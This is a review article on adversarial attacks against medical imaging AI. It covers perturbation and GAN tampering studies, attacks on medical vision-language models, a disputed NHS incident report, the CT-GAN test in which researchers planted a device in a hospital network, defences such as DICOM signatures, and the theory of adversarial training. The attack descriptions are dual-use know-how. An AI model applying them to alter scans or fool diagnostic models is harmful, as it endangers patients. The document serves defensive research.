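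Bortsova and colleagues also simulated a developer with a small private data set. They split the images in half, trained the target models on a tenth of one half (about 4,000 photographs in the retinal task), and gave the attacker all of the other half. The pretrained retinal model's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the attacker's model had the same design as the target, and to 0.45 when the designs differed. The falls were much smaller for X-rays, from 0.69 to 0.58 or 0.62, and for lymph nodes, from 0.79 to 0.73 or 0.75. Keeping the training data private therefore gave good protection in the X-ray and lymph node tasks but very little in the retinal task.

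Attacks hardly affected small models trained from scratch, but the retinal one had an AUC of only 0.61 even on unaltered images. A developer who gave up pretraining to gain this resistance would lose most of the model's usefulness. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of security-critical systems to consider using unusual designs, starting from random weights and publishing less detail about the model, but only alongside explicit defences and only if performance doesn't suffer much. They also warn that attackers can easily get round many defences once they know about them.

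Their results cast doubt on the claim that medical models are very easy to attack. In the black-box tests, the changes became visible before they were highly effective. At the chosen budget, the changes left a faint visible pattern on X-rays but were almost invisible on the other two kinds of image. The researchers judged visibility by eye and with a similarity measure, without a blinded test of radiologists.

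### Altered mammograms and human readers

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, did test radiologists, but with a different kind of altered image. They trained a cancer classifier and two GAN generators on 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. One generator inserted cancerous-looking tissue into normal mammograms, and the other removed it from mammograms of patients with cancer.

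The classifier had an AUC of 0.82 on real test images and classified 363 of them correctly. Altering those 363 images changed its answer on 251 of them (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer changed the answer on 42 of 44 images, and inserting them changed it on 209 of 319.

Five breast-imaging radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and marked each as real, fake or unsure. They identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The best reader classified 82% of all images correctly, and the least experienced 53%, little better than guessing. One reader with 12 years of experience recognised every real image but only 35% of the fakes.

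Before a second round, the readers studied 100 real images next to their altered versions. Two readers became better at spotting fakes, one improving from 51% to 65% and the other from 35% to 51%, but the first also began to reject more real images. The least experienced reader fell from 44% to 27%.

The study is often relevant to discussions of tampering, but it provides little evidence about the need for adversarial training. The generators changed the medical content, with no limit on how much any pixel could change. If someone erases a tumour from a mammogram, a classifier that outputs "no cancer" is correct about the altered image. Adversarial training probably would not help, because it assumes that the diagnosis stays the same. The radiologists were also not asked for a diagnosis, so the study doesn't measure how often the images would have misled them in practice. They worked with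 reduced-resolution images, which may have hidden some clues.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some recent attacks on chest X-ray models redraw the image. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used an image generator that rebuilds an X-ray guided by a short text prompt. The attacker adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt until the rebuilt X-ray fools the classifier. On a task with several diseases, this cut the AUC of a DenseNet from 0.83 to 0.49, while the one-step attack cut it to 0.52 and PGD to 0.56.

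A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in a test for partial lung collapse alone, but for only 73.8% in a test for several diseases. In about a quarter of the images in the second test, the attack may therefore have changed the disease the image appeared to show as well as the model's answer.

The comparison with older attacks is also less reliable than it seems. In the one-condition test, PGD only lowered a ResNet's AUC from 0.756 to 0.745, although white-box PGD had reduced the AUC of Finlayson and colleagues' ResNets to 0. PGD takes several steps, so it should normally do more damage than the one-step attack, but it did less on some of the networks. Pal and colleagues don't give a perturbation budget for either method, and a badly tuned PGD attack seems a likelier explanation than an unusually robust ResNet.

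Newer vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, evidently share this weakness. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), PGD reduced the accuracy of medical models of this kind, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, to about 25–26% across eight types of image, including CT, MRI and ultrasound.

In *When Background Matters* (2026), Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues attacked six vision-language models without access to their parameters. Two were medical models, and two were commercial general-purpose ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. The attack locates the medically important part of an image and leaves it unchanged. It then alters patches of the background by up to 16 grey levels to try to draw the model's attention to them, using four public image networks as substitutes for the target model. It also alters the accompanying text.

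An AI judge scored how far each answer had moved towards a plausible but wrong diagnosis, on a scale where 1 is the most successful attack. On three of the models, the full attack scored 0.74 for Qwen2.5-VL, an open general-purpose model, 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 for the medical model MedVLM-R1. When only the image was changed, the scores were 0.47, 0.26 and 0.28. Much of the effect therefore came from the changes to the text, which adversarial training on images would not address.

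These scores are not error rates, and the main comparison has no score for unaltered images. That score is needed to judge the attacks' effect because such models make many mistakes even without an attack. In *SafeMed-R1*'s tests, the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision answered only 50.4% of questions correctly before any attack. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which mainly concerns general vision-language models, includes a similar demonstration on 100 chest X-rays. It counts each wrong diagnosis as a successful attack, so judging its result also requires the error rate without an attack.

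The same problem is more serious in the largest recent comparison, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven attacks on seven networks and four medical data sets, with pixel changes limited to between 2 and 32 grey levels. Black-box attacks succeeded 91–93% of the time between vision transformers, a newer type of network, and 72–82% of the time between convolutional networks, the older type. But the networks had been trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and could not make the medical diagnoses even without an attack. The percentages are therefore almost no guide to how often an attack would change a diagnosis.

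Researchers have also begun to study medical foundation models, large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks. *BAPLe++* (2026) examines whether backdoors transfer between them. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model during adaptation so that a hidden trigger in an image later produces the attacker's chosen answer. Ordinary adversarial training is not designed to stop backdoor attacks, which differ from attacks that alter the scans given to a model that hasn't been tampered with.

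### From the laboratory to a hospital

The budgets in these experiments differ by a factor of 16 or more, so ranking the models by their drop in accuracy would be meaningless.

| Study | Largest change per pixel, in grey levels out of 255 | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, main results | At most 1 | White-box |
| Bortsova and colleagues | About 2.5 | Black-box, no queries |
| Finlayson and colleagues, PGD | About 2.5 or 5, depending on the brightness scale | Both |
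| Ghosh and colleagues | 16, in the background only | Black-box |
| Paschali and colleagues | Not given | Black-box |
| Zhou and colleagues | No limit | Altered images only |

The white-box results show that ordinary training gives a classifier almost no protection against a fully informed attacker, but they don't measure how likely such an attacker is. The black-box results of Bortsova and colleagues are closer to the situation a manufacturer faces, though they may understate what an attacker could do by sending scans to the product and studying its outputs.

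Nearly all the attacks also require someone to change the image file after the scanner produces it and before the model reads it. This is easy in the experiments because the researchers feed altered images straight into the network. Hospital software may crop, resize or compress a scan first, which could weaken a finely tuned change. The exception is the patch attack from Finlayson and colleagues, who suggested that someone could stick a patch on a camera lens and affect every photograph, although they tested patches only digitally.

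Harm to a patient also depends on what happens after the model produces its result. Ma and colleagues thought that invisible changes to an image would have very limited effect where medical experts also read the images, since the experts would still see the disease. The risk is greater when a model works alone or decides which scans a radiologist reads first, because a false "normal" could then delay the reading that would have corrected it.

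## Whether attacks occur in hospitals, from incident records

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented case of anyone using adversarial examples against an imaging model in clinical use. Hospitals suffer many other cyberattacks, mostly ransomware and data theft. Developers deciding what to spend on security therefore have plenty of evidence that networks need protection, but almost none that models need adversarial training. Undetected attacks wouldn't affect these decisions, because developers respond to the risks they know about. The lack of known attacks is a plausible reason for skipping adversarial training, but incident records can't show whether it was the developers' reason.

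### The one reported attack

AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes an attack at an unnamed NHS trust in the east of England, supposedly confirmed in May 2026. An intruder reportedly took over an account that transferred images from the hospital's archive to an AI screening product. Over about six weeks, the intruder added the same faint pattern to between 340 and 400 chest X-rays so that the model would miss disease. The pattern changed each pixel by at most 4 grey levels. Radiologists read every X-ray anyway, and the vendor eventually noticed a shift in the model's confidence scores.

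The attack reported by AI Security Wire shouldn't count as documented. The article names no author, trust or vendor, and no hospital or regulator appears to have confirmed it. The scores that alerted the vendor were also in the middle of the range, whereas a pattern designed to produce confident negative answers should push scores towards zero. A partly successful attack could produce mid-range scores, so the mismatch doesn't prove the story false. The trust reportedly plans to publish a full incident report, which could settle the matter.

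### Recalls and adverse-event reports

In November 2024, researchers at Johns Hopkins and Yale matched 950 AI-enabled devices to entries in FDA's recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls* gives the main reasons:

| Reason | Recalls |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 |
| Delayed functionality | 44 |
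| Physical hazard | 14 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 |

These recall categories describe what went wrong rather than why, and none is specifically for attacks. If an altered scan caused a model to miss a tumour, the recall would probably count as a diagnostic error, along with recalls for ordinary software faults. The figures also cover all AI devices, not only imaging devices.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. This suggests that poor testing is a more common problem than tampering. However, the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the study left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so the count would not include a security vulnerability that a vendor found and fixed in a routine update.

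Another possible source is the adverse-event reports that hospitals and manufacturers send to FDA about devices that malfunction or may have harmed someone. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, asks radiology practices to assess possible safety events for such reporting. But a radiologist who sees that the model has missed an obvious pneumonia will probably report only a missed pneumonia, since nothing visible in the image suggests tampering. FDA's files and public databases of AI incidents could therefore contain an attack that nobody has recognised.

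### Ransomware and data theft

Other cyberattacks are much better documented. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) cites at least 289 incidents affecting healthcare providers in the European Union in 2024. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025. A 2024 ransomware attack on a laboratory serving King's College Hospital in London contributed to a patient's death, according to ICT&health's *What did the NHS learn after a cyberattack killed a patient?* (2026).

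Radiology practices have also been breached. AuntMinnie's *Cybersecurity* page lists one breach that affected 348,118 patients of two practices in the Pacific Northwest and another that affected more than 1.4 million people at Radiology Associates of Richmond. These incidents exposed patients' data, which is a different problem from changing their scans.

Po-Hao Chen, who chairs SIIM's security committee, told Healthcare in Europe that no published data exist on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. He also said that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, which is hard to check without data. In an earlier commentary covered by Radiology Business, E. Russell Ritenour likewise found it difficult to estimate how many hacking incidents radiology had suffered, and invisible changes to images would be even harder to count.

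### Tampering with CT scans in a permitted test

An outsider can gain access to the images in at least some hospitals. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tested this at one hospital with its permission. One night they waited for cleaners to open the doors, then entered the CT room and connected a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, between the scanner's workstation and the imaging network. They installed it in 30 seconds, hid it under a floor panel and could control it by Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

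They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The scanner sent the images over the network twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted but was still readable. Within ten minutes, the intercepting device had also picked up the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff.

Mirsky and colleagues built two GANs to alter lung scans. One fills a blanked-out part of a scan with a cancerous nodule, and the other fills it with tissue that has no large nodule. They trained both on scans from a free public collection of 888. Training took 26 hours per GAN on a single graphics card.

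The researchers tested the altered scans on three radiologists, using public scans rather than scans of the hospital's patients. Before the radiologists knew about the tampering, they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added nodules and called 94% of those with removed nodules healthy. After a warning, they were still misled by 60% of the added nodules and 87% of the removals. A lung-cancer screening model got every altered scan wrong. When the researchers simply pasted real nodules into healthy scans, one radiologist recognised all ten fakes, so the GANs clearly added realism.

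Unlike a typical small-perturbation attack, CT-GAN changes only one small region of the scan, with no limit on the size of the change. The region is a cube of 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a side, or 32,768 in total. Ignoring the software's rescaling, that is about 0.02% of a scan with 157 million voxels. Inside the cube, air-filled lung can turn into solid tissue, which far exceeds any limit meant to keep changes invisible.

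Adversarial training wouldn't help here, just as it wouldn't with Zhou and colleagues' altered mammograms, because a model that reports an added nodule is correctly describing the altered scan.

The test also shows that an attacker who gets into the network may do better to add a fake tumour than to use an adversarial example. If a radiologist reads every scan, a fake tumour can fool both the radiologist and the model, while the faint changes in an adversarial example fool only the model. Faint changes would suit an attacker better where software decides alone, or where the image needs to look genuine to someone who might inspect it later.

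### Motives and access

The motives researchers have proposed are hypothetical. Mirsky and colleagues describe a patient who buys disability insurance, fakes an accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan. They also suggest that someone might sabotage a rival's research or give a political candidate a false cancer diagnosis, or that an extortionist might alter a few scans and charge the hospital to find out which ones. At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno described much the same extortion scheme as a future threat, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*.

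According to the law firm Reed Smith, Zhou and colleagues thought that healthcare providers might alter images to increase their revenue and that companies might do so to improve clinical trial results. These motives are the most relevant to adversarial training because the attacker may already control the images and may need to fool only software.

| Motive | How the attacker could reach the images | Would an invisible change be enough? |
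|---|---|---|
| Billing fraud by a provider | Already has them | Yes, if the insurer's software decides the claim |
| Better drug-trial results | May handle them as part of the trial | Yes, if a model measures the outcome without human review |
| Disability fraud by a patient | Through a clinic's files or a disc carried between hospitals | Probably not, since a doctor has to see the injury |
| False diagnosis of a chosen person | Through the hospital network or an insider | Not if a radiologist reads the scan |
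| Extortion | Through the hospital network | Possibly, if the hospital relies heavily on the model |

To succeed with an invisible change, an attacker needs both access to the images and a rough idea of how the model will respond. Attacks built on substitute models had very uneven success in the laboratory. A provider with a licence for the same product would have an advantage, because it could submit altered scans repeatedly and study the outputs.

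An outsider can reach some archives over the internet, which is much easier than hiding a computer under a hospital floor. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves identified 3,627 medical imaging servers that anyone could reach from the public internet. Only 0.14% of them, or about five, used TLS, the standard encryption for network connections. Huq and Alves work for a security vendor, which has an interest in finding such problems, and an exposed server isn't proof that anyone has changed an image on it.

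### Safeguards outside the model

Hospitals and manufacturers can make images harder to alter without retraining any model, most directly by using digital signatures. The scanner calculates a short code from the image data and signs it with a secret key. Any program that later opens the file can check whether the data still match the code. Changing even one signed pixel by one grey level breaks the match, so a signature protects against faint perturbations and fake tumours, provided the change comes after signing and the receiving software checks the signature.

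DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already supports digital signatures. Mirsky and colleagues found that some archive vendors offered the feature but had not seen a hospital use it. The radiologist Benoît Desjardins said in Healthcare Innovation's *Imaging Systems Vulnerable to Cyberattack* that manufacturers often don't implement the signature a scanner would add. He has also urged manufacturers to check signatures routinely and warn users when one is missing, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

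Managing the keys is a large part of the difficulty. tmart234 points out in *DICOM Security 102* that a hospital has to distribute and maintain them across a dozen vendors' devices, some of which run very old operating systems. The DICOM standard also lets a manufacturer sign only part of a file, which leaves the rest open to change.

Encryption protects images while they travel between machines. It is widely available, but an archive software company with more than 2,000 installations told Mirsky and colleagues that hospitals using its software did not turn encryption on because it was not common practice. Some older equipment can't use it.

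Access control limits who can open or change a file, and network separation stops ordinary hospital computers from connecting to scanners and archives. Separation alone would not have stopped the permitted test, because the Raspberry Pi was already on the imaging side of the network.

Signatures and encryption offer little protection against a dishonest provider. A clinic that controls the scanner and its keys can alter an image before signing it. A photograph taken with a sticker on the camera lens would also carry a valid signature. Adversarial training may be more useful in these cases because it doesn't depend on where the change was made, though it helps only against the kinds of change used in training.

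Developers may still prefer to spend on encryption and access control, which also reduce data theft and limit some routes for ransomware. Hospitals already face both threats and ask vendors about them. However, the budgets for security and model training overlap only partly, because hospitals pay for much of their own network security, while the manufacturer pays to train the model.

### What the ACR and SIIM guidelines recommend

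The cybersecurity guidelines that SIIM featured at its 2026 meeting are a white paper from August 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, its main recommendations include controlled access, encryption, backups, firewalls, security updates and incident response teams. The white paper also recommends disabling unused network ports and allowing only approved applications to run.

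*5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity guidance*, in Radiology Business, lists "monitoring for adversarial threats" among the white paper's ways to reduce risks from AI and cloud services. That phrase could refer to adversarial examples or to hostile intruders. Neither news summary mentions adversarial training.

The second document is the practice parameter on imaging AI, which the American College of Radiology approved at its 2026 annual meeting. It recommends encrypting data in transit and in storage, restricting AI tools to approved networks and users, and keeping auditable logs. It also recommends testing each product on local scans and watching for declining performance. It encourages manufacturers to disclose summaries of their training data and results for different patient groups. It doesn't mention adversarial examples or recommend disclosing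 robust accuracy, so a hospital could follow the whole document without learning whether a product resists attack.

Some radiologists have heard of adversarial training elsewhere. *ECR*, an AuntMinnieEurope report from the same 2026 congress, quotes Cuocolo's suggestion that developers defend models by training them on attacked images.

### Why an attack could go unnoticed

If a hospital has no digital signature or original copy to check an altered scan against, staff have little reason to suspect anything other than an ordinary model error. If no radiologist checks the model's answer, they may not notice the error at all.

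Searching an archive afterwards would be difficult too. Suppose that an attacker had altered 10 scans out of a million, and that a detector caught all 10 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Staff would have about 10,000 flagged scans to investigate, of which 99.9% would be false alarms. (The numbers are only an illustration, and a better detector would produce fewer.)

Hospitals don't appear to have any duty to run such a search, and the practice parameter doesn't recommend one. Following its advice on monitoring could reveal a large attack that lowered a product's accuracy over several weeks, but a few altered scans would hardly affect the average.

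## How much data and computing robust training needs, in theory and in dataset counts

In theory, a robust model can need far more training images than an ordinary one, and medical developers often have few labelled scans. This shortage only partly explains why adversarial training is rare, because later proofs and experiments showed that most of the extra images don't need labels, and hospitals have many unlabelled scans. The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has been harder to avoid. The extra computing is manageable for X-rays but heavy for 3D scans and pathology slides.

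### The Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of labelled examples needed for clean accuracy with the number needed for robust accuracy. They used an artificial problem that is simple enough for proofs. Each image has d pixels and belongs to one of two equally common classes, say "sick" and "healthy". The average sick image is a list of d numbers, μ, and the average healthy image is its opposite, −μ. Every image is its class average plus random noise:

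$$x = y\,\mu + \sigma z, \qquad y = \pm 1$$

Here y is the class, z is standard Gaussian noise drawn independently for each pixel, and σ sets the noise strength. A typical entry of μ is about 1 in size, and σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). Within that noise limit, ordinary training needs only one labelled image. A linear classifier that uses this image as its weights will very probably reach 99% clean accuracy.

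Robust accuracy takes more images. Against an attacker who can change each pixel by ε, where ε is at most 1/4, averaging the labelled images (with the signs of the healthy ones reversed) gives 99% robust accuracy once their number n satisfies

$$n \ge C\,\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

for some constant C. Schmidt and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction. When the noise is at its maximum and n is below another constant times ε²√d / log d, no learning method does noticeably better under attack than a classifier that always gives the same answer. For a fixed ε, the number of images needed for robustness therefore grows roughly with √d, while ordinary learning still needs only one.

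The √d comes from noise in the weights. Averaging n images leaves an error of about σ/√n in each weight. These errors mostly cancel out on an unaltered image. But an attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so under attack the errors add up and strengthen the attack. To keep the attack weaker than the true signal, n has to exceed roughly ε²σ², and at the maximum noise level σ² is proportional to √d.

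### What the theorem predicts for scans

An image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 50,176, so √d = 224. The formula multiplies √d by ε², which reduces 224 to 14 at the largest budget the theorem covers, and by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. It would therefore be wrong to conclude, even for the artificial problem, that a robust model needs 224 times as many scans. For example, if every entry of μ is 1 or −1 and the noise is 9.8 times as large, one labelled image gives about 99% clean accuracy and ten give about 99% robust accuracy at ε = 1/4. If ε is below about 0.017, one image is enough for both, according to the theorem.

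Real scans also break the model's assumptions. The model's noise is independent from pixel to pixel, but neighbouring pixels in a scan are strongly correlated. Doubling an X-ray's width and height by interpolation adds no information, yet it doubles √d to 448. For a CT scan with 157 million voxels, √d would be about 12,500. Scans of sick patients don't all vary around one average image, and no one can learn a real diagnosis from a single scan.

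Schmidt and colleagues themselves gave a counterexample. In their second model, every pixel is either 1 or −1 and matches its class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more images to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each pixel to 1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, so one image is enough again. The extra need for data therefore depends on the kind of image. Rounding also helped on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10's colour photographs. Scans contain many meaningful shades of grey, so rounding would probably destroy information needed for diagnosis.

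Experiments support the general claim that robust learning needs more data. Researchers trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Robust learning needed significantly more images than standard learning to reach any given accuracy. As the SVHN training set grew, accuracy on clean images levelled off well before accuracy on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, robustness generalised poorly, with a network resisting attacks on nearly all of its training images but only 47% of new ones.

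### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

More data might not be enough. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no model can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, however many examples it trains on. Each example has one strong feature, which matches the correct class 95% of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature is mostly noise, but its average leans very slightly towards the correct class.

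Suppose there are 50,176 weak features, each leaning toward the right answer by an average of 3/224, or about 0.013. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so each feature is almost useless alone, but averaging all of them gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.027 toward the wrong answer reverses the lean, and the same classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five percentage points.

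Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier for this problem with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. In a chest X-ray, the strong feature might be a visible nodule and the weak ones faint texture across the lungs. The proof doesn't establish whether real diagnostic models gain much from such texture, which has to be tested empirically.

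Other researchers dispute that accuracy and robustness must conflict for real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that standard image datasets allow both. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) explains that if images from different classes are far enough apart, a classifier can give the same answer when each image is slightly changed without making mistakes. Measurements on several datasets found enough distance for typical perturbation budgets. This may not hold for medical images, because an X-ray with a small early tumour may differ from a healthy one in very few pixels, whereas a picture of a cat differs from one of a lorry in most of them.

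A model may also lose accuracy in adversarial training because it is too simple. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes Nakkiran's proposal that robust classifiers must be more complex. This fits the results of Mądry and colleagues, some of whose small networks gave the same answer for every image after adversarial training.

A third reply is that robust training loses accuracy because data is limited. In a simple curve-fitting problem in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary training shrank as the sample grew, and adding unlabelled points mostly removed it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that unlabelled data can eliminate the trade-off in linear regression. But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*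 (2020) cites a proof that more training data can also widen the gap. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes a setting in which adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case. These theorems don't contradict one another because they describe different problems, none of which involves medical scans.

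In practice, robust models still tend to be less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. The average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. These figures are for limits on the change per pixel. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the models. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, and the losses on the other two datasets barely change.

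*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* notes that if robustness lowers performance on ordinary images, a designer may prefer the more accurate model and give up on robustness. Medical developers have strong reason to make that choice, because validation measures performance on clean images and there are no known attackers to defend against.

Tsipras and colleagues found, however, that adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, because it worked like a form of augmentation. This could help medicine. The gain was clear on MNIST and weaker on photographs, and with larger training sets adversarial training lowered clean accuracy instead.

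### Images without labels

Much of the extra data can be unlabelled. A model needs labels to learn which scans show disease, but not to learn to give the same answer for a scan and a slightly altered copy. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the expected error under attack into these two parts, accuracy and stability, and showed that unlabelled images can improve stability.

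Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a three-step method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to guess labels for the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" proves a result in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. If n₀ labelled images are enough for modest clean accuracy, the same labels are enough for 99.9% robust accuracy, provided the developer also has enough unlabelled images. The proof requires 72 times as many unlabelled images as the number of labelled images that would give the same robust accuracy. That factor is constant and probably larger than necessary, but it could still mean a lot of scans.

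Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved a similar result for the case where one labelled image is enough for clean accuracy. Adding a constant times ε²√d unlabelled images then gives 99% robust accuracy. They also tested this by hiding most of the labels in two standard datasets. The table shows accuracy under a 20-step attack.

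| Training images | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 labelled (CIFAR-10) or 1,000 labelled (SVHN) | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| The same, plus 32,000 or 60,000 unlabelled | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| All labelled | 55.5% | 86.2% |

By these figures, adding the images without labels gave 94% of the gain from adding them with labels on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN, a little less than the "over 95%" in the paper's summary.

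Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10's labelled ones. Robust accuracy rose to 62.5%, from 55.4% for the best earlier method without extra data, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Self-training on the same images without the adversarial step gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. On SVHN, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones for 531,000 extra images improved robust accuracy by at most one percentage point.

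These results weaken the argument that scarce labels keep medical developers from using adversarial training, since unlabelled scans are often easy to obtain. But the experiments had two advantages that a hospital may lack.

Carmon and colleagues used unusually relevant unlabelled images, which they selected with a classifier from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They also proved that if only half of the unlabelled images are relevant, the method needs twice as many relevant images, and so four times as many in total.

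The classes were also fairly balanced, whereas most diseases are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an archive has 500,000 unlabelled scans, 1% of them showing the disease, and that the first model correctly classifies 90% of both the diseased and the healthy scans. It would correctly label 4,500 scans as diseased but also give that label to 49,500 healthy ones, so about 92% of its "disease" labels would be wrong. The developer could keep only the most confident labels, but would lose many of the diseased scans too.

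### Robust overfitting

Even with enough images, adversarial training can leave a network less robust on new images if it runs too long. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least don't get much worse, when developers keep training them after they fit the training set. In adversarially trained networks, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust accuracy on new images peaks and then falls, while the network continues to improve on its training images. The peak often comes soon after the developer first reduces the size of the training steps.

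| Dataset | Budget in grey levels | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment made plain PGD training about as good as TRADES, a newer method that balances clean and robust accuracy and had seemed clearly better. Larger networks didn't prevent the overfitting. Penalties on large weights and heavier data augmentation worked no better than early stopping, and only adding unlabelled data sometimes did. The largest drop in robust accuracy was on ImageNet, which has over a million training images, so a large dataset doesn't necessarily prevent robust overfitting.

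Early stopping leaves less data for training, which is a problem when a medical collection is small. The developer has to set aside labelled scans and regularly measure the model's robust accuracy on them during training. If only 200 patients in the collection have the disease and 40 of them are set aside, the model learns from only 160 patients with the disease. The estimate from those 40 would also be rough, so the developer might stop at the wrong time. A developer who followed ordinary practice and trained to the end could conclude that adversarial training doesn't work.

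Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that overfitting need not ruin robustness. Under certain conditions, including well-separated classes, infinitely many large networks fit the altered training images almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new images. The proof does not show that ordinary training procedures find these networks.

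### Labelled scans and generated photographs

Some public medical collections are larger than the datasets researchers used to develop adversarial training. The attack experiments on medical models used the following collections.

| Collection | Size |
|---|---|
| Microscope images of lymph nodes | 327,680 images |
| Chest X-rays | 112,120 images |
| Retinal photographs | 88,702 images |
| Mammograms | 4,346 images |
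| Skin lesions | 1,300 photographs |
| Lung CT | 888 scans |
| Brain MRI | 27 scans |
| *For comparison:* CIFAR-10 training set | 50,000 images |
| *For comparison:* ImageNet | About 1.2 million images |

Dataset sizes are not directly comparable. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, while a collection of 100,000 X-rays may have only a few hundred that show a rare disease. A CT scan contains hundreds of slices, so 888 scans hold far more image data than 888 X-rays, though slices from one patient are similar.

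A shortage of expert labels also limits robust training. Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation in the Era of Large Language Models* that relatively few diverse, high-quality imaging datasets exist, and even fewer have expert labels that others can reuse. Assuming an expert needs 30 seconds to label an X-ray and 15 minutes to outline a tumour, 50,000 X-ray labels would take about 420 hours and 50,000 tumour outlines would take 12,500 hours. Flanders and colleagues report that large language models can now produce accurate labels from radiologists' written reports, which would make classification labels much cheaper. Segmentation would benefit less because reports don't normally contain tumour outlines.

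The best robust models for photographs are trained on far more images than any of these collections contains, but most of those images are artificial. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used images generated by a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, and no photographs from outside the training set. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) increased the number of generated images to 300 million, or 6,000 for every real training image in CIFAR-10. The table combines that paper's result with figures collected in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026). Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with a budget of 8 grey levels.

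| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
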